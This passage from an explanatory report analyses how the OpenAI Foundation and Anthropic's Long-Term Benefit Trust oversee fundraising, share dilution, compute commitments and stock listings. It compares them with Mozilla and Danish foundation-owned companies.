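To do this, the Foundation must learn the terms before the Group signs, have suitable replacement directors, and be willing to alarm investors and staff. Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed how disruptive such a step can be. The power probably works best as a warning, because directors who know the Foundation can remove them have a reason to take its concerns seriously. That effect is weaker at OpenAI because nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be threatening their own removal.

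According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate, stockholders can also remove the Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a nine-member board, these stockholders could remove three directors in a year and would have to wait until the next year to complete the removal of a majority. The Foundation would choose the replacements each time.

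A two-thirds vote would also be hard to reach. If each share has one vote, and the Foundation used its 26% to oppose a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. At the time of the recapitalisation, that would have required Microsoft's support, because employees and other investors together held only 47% of all shares.

Not For Private Gain still describes the stockholders' power as a weakness, because investors could use it against directors they considered too focused on the mission. Even the prospect of a vote might make directors more cautious. But the annual limit prevents a sudden takeover of the board, and the Foundation can keep appointing people who share its views.

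The stockholders' power also extends only to OpenAI Group, so they cannot remove the Foundation's directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can use a "kill switch" to remove the people who protect its mission.

### How new shares dilute the Foundation's stake

The Foundation's financial stake can shrink even while its control of the board stays the same. The February 2026 round shows how. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the money arrived, which made the company worth $840 billion afterwards. A holder with 26% beforehand who bought no new shares would end up with:

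26% × $730 billion ÷ $840 billion = 22.6%

This illustration assumes that the Foundation still owned exactly 26% before the round, that all the money bought new shares at the same price, and that OpenAI issued no other stock. The Foundation's actual holding may differ. The table applies the same calculation to the round's final total of $122 billion and to the $15 billion that OpenAI had reportedly raised by 12 November 2026.

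| | OpenAI's valuation | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake | Group directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the February round | $730 billion | 26% | $190 billion | All |
| After $110 billion | $840 billion | 22.6% | $190 billion | All |
| After $122 billion | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion | All |
| After another $15 billion in November | $1.25 trillion | 22.0% | $275 billion | All |

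The first round does not reduce the value of the stake, because the new investors' money makes the company more valuable. The stake would lose value if the Group sold the shares too cheaply, so a charity has a reason to care about the price even when it has no vote on the sale. To keep its 26%, the Foundation would have had to buy $28.6 billion of the first $110 billion. That would have been difficult for a charity whose wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI stock.

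OpenAI's figure of 26% dates from October 2025. *The New York Times*, quoted by Slashdot, still used it in December 2026 and noted that it excluded the Foundation's rights to further shares. The only later figure is Not For Private Gain's estimate of 22.3%, which relies on the same assumptions as the illustration.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) also reports the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, but not its percentage stake. If the $140.2 billion of stock in that total was still 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $540 billion. Investors have since more than doubled that valuation, so the $167 billion total is out of date.

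The Foundation's warrant, which gives it rights to more shares, could partly reverse the dilution. OpenAI says the warrant pays out more stock the further the share price is above its target after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The same incentive could make the Foundation's directors more willing to accept financing that promises rapid growth.

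OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but according to Not For Private Gain, it has not said where its own 5% would come from. The Group could issue new shares without the Foundation's written approval if they carried no vote on directors. Giving those shares to the government would raise no money and would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22% to 20.9%, a loss of about $14 billion at the November valuation. Only the Foundation could give away shares it already owned. If it supplied the full 5%, its stake would fall to 17% and it would lose $62.5 billion.

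None of this has to affect the Foundation's control, because the memorandum doesn't tie the Class N rights to a minimum holding of ordinary shares. In principle, the Foundation could hold 1% of the ordinary stock and still choose the whole board. Investors can't dilute the Class N rights by buying other shares, since the Foundation must approve any new Class N stock and most other stock with a vote on directors.

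Dilution makes it easier for other stockholders to remove directors the Foundation appointed. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 10%, the support needed from other stockholders would drop from about 90% of their shares to 74%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements.

### Does the Foundation have too little power or too much?

Not For Private Gain calls the new structure a significant downgrade, because the nonprofit used to control the management of the whole business, but considers the Foundation's rights a real improvement on OpenAI's original December 2024 plan.

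Fried and Reiter worry that people who answer only to themselves can harm both investors and the mission. They think the 2023 dismissal harmed both, because it nearly destroyed the company and many of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, and they describe the Foundation as holding "veto rights over major transactions". That description is accurate for mergers but overstates the Foundation's power over fundraising. The danger they describe comes mainly from the Foundation's power to replace directors, so changing which decisions need its approval would not affect it much.

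A more useful criticism of the list itself comes from Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA, who argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog) that OpenAI's structure "fires on the wrong triggers" and can miss commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint. For example, OpenAI's compute commitments could force it to put revenue ahead of the mission for years, but the Foundation doesn't have to approve computing contracts, however large.

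The Foundation could fix part of this without changing the certificate. It could appoint directors willing to add a rule to the Group's governance guidelines requiring executives to report large share sales, loans and compute commitments to the Foundation before signing them. The Group would then need the Foundation's written approval to remove the rule.

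## How does the board oversee new rounds, computing contracts and a stock listing?

OpenAI Group's directors must authorise new shares, and according to press reports from April 2026, they have also questioned the company's computing contracts. There is much less evidence about whether they voted on the largest contracts or set limits before executives negotiated them. Most of these decisions don't need the OpenAI Foundation's consent, so the Foundation depends on the company's directors to notice when OpenAI is committing to spend more than it can afford.

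### Why a computing contract is a financing decision

A company that signs a compute commitment promises to make fixed payments for years, even though it sells no shares and borrows no money. Some of these contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. If revenue doesn't cover the payments, the company has to sell shares, borrow, cut other spending or renegotiate. A board asked to approve a share sale at that point may have little choice, because the earlier contract created the need for the money.

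Suppose an AI company signs a three-year computing contract with rising payments. It plans for revenue to match its costs each year, but revenue comes in 20% below plan.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | $50 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion |
| Actual revenue | $40 billion | $56 billion | $72 billion |
| Computing payments | $30 billion | $45 billion | $60 billion |
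| Other costs | $20 billion | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Gap to finance | $10 billion | $14 billion | $18 billion |

The company needs $42 billion. If investors value it at $400 billion before investing, selling $42 billion of new shares would reduce a 26% stake to 23.5%. If the missed targets convince them it is worth only $200 billion, the stake would fall to 21.5%. Companies with large fixed payments tend to have the greatest need for money when their share price is low.

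OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. *The Information* had reported two days earlier that OpenAI would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, compared with the $25 billion it had planned in February. The extra $20 billion is as much as OpenAI was trying to raise in its autumn funding round. Higher spending, rather than lower revenue, may explain part of the increase.

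OpenAI expects a much larger gap in 2028. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company forecast spending $121 billion on computing for AI research that year and burning $85 billion, even after nearly doubling its sales. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company could reduce its spending on training. The savings would depend on its contracts, because it might still owe rent on computers it no longer used for training.

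### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

In autumn 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. By April 2026 he had cut the figure to about $600 billion, according to *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column republished by ThePrint. Deutscher cites a figure of more than $665 billion from *The Information* in July.

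| Figure | What it describes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Commitments, as Altman described them in autumn 2025 | Eight years |
| About $600 billion | Planned spending on rented servers, spring 2026 | "Coming years" |
| More than $665 billion | Chip and data centre commitments, July 2026 | Not given |
| $121 billion | Forecast spending on computing for AI research | 2028 only |

The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures may cover different periods. The first averages $175 billion a year over eight years. The second would average $75 billion a year over eight years, but $150 billion over four, which is much closer to the first. The 2028 forecast suggests a period shorter than eight years, because research computing alone would cost $121 billion that year.

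The figures also mix plans with contracts. A company can't normally cancel more than half of its binding contracts within six months without heavy penalties, so much of the $1.4 trillion was probably planned spending. The July figure seems closer to what OpenAI had promised to pay. Directors need to see the committed amount for each year and the cost of cancelling each contract, because they can't tell from a single total how much of the spending is binding.

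### Suppliers that are also investors

Some of OpenAI's largest suppliers own part of the company. In OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses to train and run its models, committed $30 billion, and Amazon, which rents servers to OpenAI, committed up to $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and five gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, three for running models and two for training them. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

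An investor that sells chips or servers can therefore get part of its money back as payment for them. This can be sensible, because a supplier that owns shares has a reason to keep OpenAI supplied during a shortage and also loses money if OpenAI fails.

But it makes the price of the shares harder to judge. At February's valuation of $840 billion, Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.6% of the company. If OpenAI had also agreed to pay Nvidia $3 billion more for chips than they were worth, Nvidia would in effect have paid $27 billion for its shares, and the true valuation would have been $756 billion. There is no public evidence that OpenAI overpaid, but a director who read only the share agreement could not have known whether it did. The board would have to review both contracts and compare the chip prices with what other customers pay.

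OpenAI's data centre in Ohio has more of these connections. In August 2026 the company signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Nvidia will support the financing of the first five gigawatts, supply all the chips and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Nvidia's backing is worth up to $105 billion and the first 800 megawatts are expected by 2028.

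The lease could therefore run into the late 2040s, long after most of the current directors have left. If OpenAI struggled to pay the rent, it would have to negotiate with a chip supplier that is also a shareholder and a landlord owned by another shareholder. Those shareholders might be more patient than a bank, but they might also ask for cheap shares or more control in return.

### Directors' questions about data centres

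*OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (*Wall Street Journal*, 27 April 2026) provides the best evidence that OpenAI's directors have challenged this spending. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that directors had examined the data centre deals more closely in recent months and had questioned why Altman wanted still more computing power while growth was slowing. Bisnow, summarising the same report, wrote that the directors were pushing for a more cautious approach to new capacity.

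The directors had a clear reason to ask, because OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic, according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly warned other executives that the company might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.

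The report is weaker evidence of how much power the directors used. Quartz's summary mentions their doubts but no contract they rejected, reduced or delayed. Questions about signed deals can improve later ones, but they don't change what the company already owes.

These accounts also don't show who approved the largest contracts. Delaware law requires a board vote to issue stock, but not to rent computers. Whether Altman could sign a contract alone depended on OpenAI Group's delegation of authority, a type of document that companies rarely publish. A board would normally expect to vote on a commitment worth tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's directors may have approved every one. Their oversight depended on whether they did so before executives had agreed on the main terms.

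Altman and Friar called the *Journal*'s report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They denied disagreeing with each other, but their statement didn't address the directors' questions. If their statement is accurate, those questions mattered even more, because neither executive was arguing for buying less.

Olson compared the data centre boom with the rush to lay fibre-optic cable in 1999, much of which sat unused for more than a decade. But Olson accepted that Altman had a point, since more computing power would help OpenAI release models quickly and stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. A nonprofit board has to worry that OpenAI may lose its influence over how AI develops if it buys too little computing power, and that it may have to put revenue first for years to pay its suppliers if it buys too much, whatever the charity's directors would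 prefer.

### The finance chief's role

A board gets much of its financial information from the chief financial officer, who prepares the forecasts and can explain what a contract will cost. The CFO is often the executive best placed to tell directors that a plan is too expensive.

In April 2026 *The Information* reported that Altman had left Friar out of conversations with investors and meetings about important financial decisions. It called her absence from one meeting "notable and awkward" because she had attended an earlier conversation on the same subject (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team*). Since August 2025 Friar had also reported to Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, rather than Altman.

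Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026) reports that Friar doubted that OpenAI was ready to list its shares in 2026 and that its revenue could support $600 billion of spending on servers. If the account is right, Altman excluded the executive most likely to object. The directors could then have received forecasts from someone who didn't know what Altman was discussing with investors.

Altman and Friar disputed this in a joint statement, saying that both had been "directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. The denial is specific about computing contracts but doesn't cover conversations with investors. Friar's participation gives it some weight, though an executive who still works for the company isn't free to contradict its chief executive in public.

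The reporting line has since changed. Simo went on medical leave in April, and by August she was out and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was running daily operations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It is not clear whom Friar reports to now. Whoever it is, directors can protect themselves by meeting the finance chief regularly without the chief executive. They can also refuse to consider a financing proposal until the finance chief has reviewed it.

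### The autumn 2026 round

As AI stocks fell in autumn 2026, some investors cut their commitments. OpenAI lowered its valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

Investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November. CNBC reported a figure of $15 billion six days later, but that now looks doubtful, or may have included money that had not arrived. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, the *Financial Times* still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of the adviser's wealthy clients wanted to invest and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting".

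At a burn rate of $45 billion a year, $11 billion lasts about three months. OpenAI also had money from the $122 billion round in March, so it was not about to run out, but it had less time to wait for good terms.

Investors also complained that they could not see enough of the company's finances. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month before. The directors should have wanted an explanation too, because they may have relied on the higher figure when they considered the round.

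If OpenAI Group's directors had set a minimum valuation of $1.4 trillion in September, executives would have had to come back to them in October. Dina's account of the reduced target doesn't mention the board, so it doesn't show whether the directors approved each change or only the final terms.

The lower price made little difference to dilution. Selling $20 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation gives investors about 1.6% of the company, compared with about 2.1% for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The attached terms probably deserved more of the board's attention. The *Financial Times* expected investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, to be the largest backers, and OpenAI would get an option to lease computing capacity in the region. An option costs little until the company uses it. Using it would give OpenAI another long-term commitment in a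 country whose government was also an investor. A charity concerned with who controls advanced AI has reason to discuss that before the money arrives.

### Plans for a stock market listing

According to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1 by 8 June 2026. American companies file an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public. Submitting it confidentially lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) comment on a draft before competitors and investors can read it. Nobody has to sign the draft, so it is not evidence that the directors had voted to list.

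OpenAI's target date for a listing has moved several times. Altman had wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. By late June, OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 because he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) reported that Friar told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner. At the start of December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of 2027. On 8 December, Brockman told a *Fortune* conference that 2027 was most likely.

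Private investors have valued OpenAI at more than $1 trillion since November, so price alone doesn't explain why it has waited to list. Reportedly, $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on a listing or a technological milestone. If directors take more time to prepare for a listing, OpenAI must do without that money unless it reaches the milestone first.

The boards gained financial expertise in July, when the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined. Vince had spent more than 25 years at Goldman Sachs, according to *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Both should be able to test a revenue forecast or a financing plan, although their companies are OpenAI customers.

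Preparing for a listing has already affected what OpenAI's staff work on. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo that Brockman sent on 3 December. The memo made "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, the company's most important measure. It said staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and plan six months ahead instead of two years. Brockman added that OpenAI would still make long-term bets, such as using AI to develop drugs.

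A company that is losing $45 billion a year has good reason to care about revenue. But a change like this doesn't need the Foundation's written approval, even though it can affect the mission as much as a clause in an investment agreement.

### What public-company rules would add

A listing would require OpenAI to publish independently audited financial statements. This would help with the complaints about its revenue figures, because audited accounts would show what OpenAI had actually earned, while annualised revenue is only a projection from a short period. Friar said in December that OpenAI's advertising had reached a $3 billion annual rate. Lichtenberg explains that this figure came from multiplying one day's sales, $8.2 million on the Monday after Thanksgiving, by 365. Friar warned against overselling the number.

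The company would also have to describe its material cash needs, including those from known contracts. Outsiders could then see roughly how much OpenAI owed for computing and when, without having to compare totals of $600 billion and $1.4 trillion. A listed company generally has to announce a major contract outside its ordinary business within four business days of signing it. The rule also covers ordinary business contracts on which a company substantially depends, so it could apply to OpenAI's computing contracts even if OpenAI argued that renting computers is its ordinary business.

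SEC rules on related-party transactions require a company to disclose most dealings above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a close relative of either, or a large shareholder has a material interest. A large shareholder is one that owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Microsoft would almost certainly qualify, but Nvidia might not. Nvidia invested $30 billion, which bought about 3.5% of the company at the March valuation. Unless it owns more, the rule might not cover some of the largest supplier deals.

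Directors would also face greater legal risk from a careless review. The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors must sign the final S-1. If it contains a material misstatement or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue the company, everyone who signed and every director. The company has almost no defence, even if the mistake was innocent. A director can avoid liability by showing they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate.

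After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief would have to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. Keeping the finance chief out of important negotiations would then be risky for the chief executive, and the finance chief would have a strong reason to insist on attending.

These rules protect people who buy shares, but they would also help the Foundation, whose directors could check what executives told them against audited figures. An investor can sue over a false statement about a computing contract, but not because an accurately described contract harms the mission. The rules don't require a company to publish how its directors voted, and most disclosure comes after signing, when the Foundation can no longer prevent the commitment.

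## How do Anthropic and other mission-controlled companies handle fundraising?

The bodies that oversee these companies mostly leave fundraising to the companies' own directors and protect the mission by controlling who those directors are. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no nonprofit controls. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but does not vote on the company's share sales. Mozilla, the charity behind the Firefox browser, has kept all the shares in its main company and relies on that company's revenue. The Danish foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg let investors buy most of the shares but keep most of the votes themselves.

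### What Anthropic's trust can decide

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with which it elects and removes a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing its shares. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) puts that majority at four of seven directors. The trust gained this power in stages. Its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that it would elect one director at first, then two, then three of what was then a five-member board.

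The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that by early October the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. If the board had split evenly over a new share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote.

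The trust influences fundraising almost entirely through these directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the listing, a simple majority of the board could issue stock already authorised in the certificate of incorporation, without asking the trust.

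Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as a transfer of most of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the 2024 version gave the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the votes. If the listing left that threshold in place, no sale of publicly traded shares could reach it, because those shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote.

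Until the listing, investors had a more specific say over new shares than the trust did. Holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Terms protecting existing investors from dilution took effect if she did not approve certain kinds of new stock, such as shares for a new employee option plan. Earlier versions of the certificate, loops adds, required either that director's approval or the votes of 61% of the board for decisions listed in an unpublished agreement.

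### Who can override the trust

Anthropic has described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the 2024 certificate, amending the trust's rights from November 2025 required either 85% of the general vote or separate majorities of the founders' stock and two groups of preferred stock. It also required approval from three-quarters of the directors. On a seven-member board that means six votes, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree, and the trust could have replaced them first.

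That makes the certificate a poor tool for overriding the trust. After reading the version amended in September 2026, loops concluded that any real override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is a serious gap because the agreement also governs who can take the trustees to court. AI Lab Watch quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers do not mention members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit.

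Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter, the scholars who described the override as a "kill switch", considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of investors could end the trust's control. Anthropic's listing then changed who holds the votes, as the company issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. It pays nothing, and new stock cannot dilute it.

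Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share is voted in the same proportions as public stockholders' votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so investors would need several years to replace the directors they elect.

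Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the people who can overrule the trust are no longer mainly outside investors, but they still have a great deal of money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

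Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, hold mainly Class N stock, which has the same financial rights as the public shares but no vote unless the law requires one. (OpenAI's Class N stock is unrelated and does elect directors.) Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Neither company can vote out a director, but both supply Anthropic with computing power. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board either, but it negotiated a contract that let it veto mergers. It is not public whether Amazon or Google negotiated anything similar.

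Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

### The decision to seek Gulf investment

In 2024 the bankrupt estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, sold Anthropic shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi fund bought a large part of the stake.

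In July 2025, *Wired* published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would itself seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

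Amodei also proposed that Anthropic accept only purely financial investments and refuse if the investors asked for more. He had opposed building large AI data centres in the region, and he admitted that the prospect of money in later rounds could make such requests harder to refuse. His proposed limit was not binding, because it was a message from the chief executive to his staff. A board could bind the chief executive to the same limit by making it a condition of prior authorisation.

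The trust had elected two of the five directors by then, Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, although it was entitled to elect three. Those two could not have blocked the plan without another director's vote. It is not publicly known whether Amodei consulted the trustees before deciding, whether they gave him advice, or whether the board voted on the policy. The directors did have to authorise the shares that Gulf investors later bought, but the company had already approached those investors by then.

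Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion round in September 2025, which valued the company at $183 billion. In February 2026, MGX, the Emirati fund that also invests in OpenAI, was one of the lead investors in a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation. Neither announcement mentioned a board seat for either fund. This is consistent with Amodei's limit, although Anthropic would not necessarily disclose side agreements about data centres or future rounds in a press release.

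### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's next private round, its Series H, valued it at $965 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis by a financial software company. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the listing raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing. At $83 a share, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

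About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees, and the rest went to stockholders who sold some of their shares. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. Its directors are therefore under less pressure than OpenAI's to accept an investor's terms this year.

Their position could weaken quickly. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company has signed leases and other deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The cash would cover about three years at that first-year rate if revenue paid for everything else, but the remaining commitments are far larger. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion. Either way, Anthropic has promised to spend about ten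 times what it raised in its record listing. The trust had no vote on those contracts, just as the OpenAI Foundation has none on OpenAI's.

Public stockholders have little power to object, because they can't outvote the founders and a PBC's directors may turn down money for the sake of the public benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's very high offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could weigh that concern against the price. They may also accept an investor whom the public might distrust, as long as they balance the interests in good faith.

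Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. They carry no vote, so the fund provides more money for Anthropic's mission without adding any control over the company's fundraising.

### Mozilla and its largest customer

The Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit, set up the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 as a taxable subsidiary to develop Firefox. The foundation owns all the shares and appoints the directors, so it has never had to negotiate a profit cap with an investor or worry about dilution.

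Mozilla depends on Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox brought in about 90% of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue and that Google provided about 85% of that. Google, which also makes a competing browser, therefore supplied about three-quarters of the corporation's revenue. The government wanted the court to ban such payments. Mozilla was not a party to the case, but Muhlheim warned that losing the payments would force deep cuts. In September 2025 the judge allowed Google to keep paying, though not for exclusivity.

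A large customer has a different kind of power from a large investor. It has no claim on future profits and no vote on a merger, and the charity can replace it when the contract ends, as Mozilla did in 2014 when it made Yahoo its default search engine in the United States. But a customer can leave, which ends the income, while an investor usually can't take back money the company has already spent. An investor's strongest threat is to refuse the next round, which matters most to a company that is losing money. OpenAI faced both risks with Microsoft, which could leave as a customer or refuse to invest more.

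Mozilla's Yahoo contract also shows how a charity can protect itself by negotiating a way out before it needs one. *Recode* reported in 2016 that if another company bought Yahoo and Mozilla found the new owner unacceptable, Mozilla could leave and still collect $375 million a year until 2019. Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, and Mozilla ended the agreement and returned to Google. Mozilla and Yahoo then sued each other over the money. Still, OpenAI's board might have wanted a similar way out in 2023.

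### What foundation-owned companies do about shares and debt

Denmark has many industrial foundations, which are self-governing nonprofits that control ordinary businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the capital of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but 77% of the votes, because its unlisted A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that investors buy.

Selling B shares dilutes such a foundation's voting power slowly. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The foundation owns 28 A shares with ten votes each, and investors own 72 B shares with one vote each. The foundation has 280 of the 352 votes, or about 80%. If the company sells another 72 B shares, the foundation's share of the capital falls to 16%, but it still has 66% of the votes. The company could sell 208 new B shares, more than tripling its total number of shares, before the foundation's votes fell to half.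 OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock have no such limit.

Danish foundations also vote directly on new shares. Issuing them requires two-thirds of both the votes and the capital represented at a stockholders' meeting, unless stockholders have already authorised the board to issue them. Novo Nordisk's foundation can therefore block an issue but can't approve one alone. The OpenAI Foundation has no comparable vote on most share sales.

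Some foundations have also written a minimum holding into their charters. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital, so Carlsberg could not sell many shares unless the foundation bought some too. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to 25% of the capital, while keeping a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Because of the old limit, the foundation had to decide in advance how much ownership it would give up for growth, which OpenAI's structure does not require of its Foundation.

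Researchers have found that foundation-owned companies tend to be cautious. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other types of owners. An earlier study of companies listed in Copenhagen, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004), found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as the others. This counts against the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be run well.

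Neither study could assign companies to owners at random. Founders often gave their foundations businesses that were already profitable, and companies that failed early or that a foundation had to sell are less likely to appear in the data. The low debt may therefore result partly from the kind of company that foundations end up owning, as well as from the foundations' influence.

The larger problem for AI is that developers commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they know what their next models will earn. A brewer can usually pay for a new plant from its profits or a modest loan. Even Novo Nordisk, whose sales roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, paid for most of its growth with profits from drugs it was already selling. A foundation that preferred low debt and few new shares would probably have kept OpenAI or Anthropic much smaller. These studies are better evidence that a nonprofit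 can own a successful company for decades than that it can do so while the company raises money as quickly as AI developers do.

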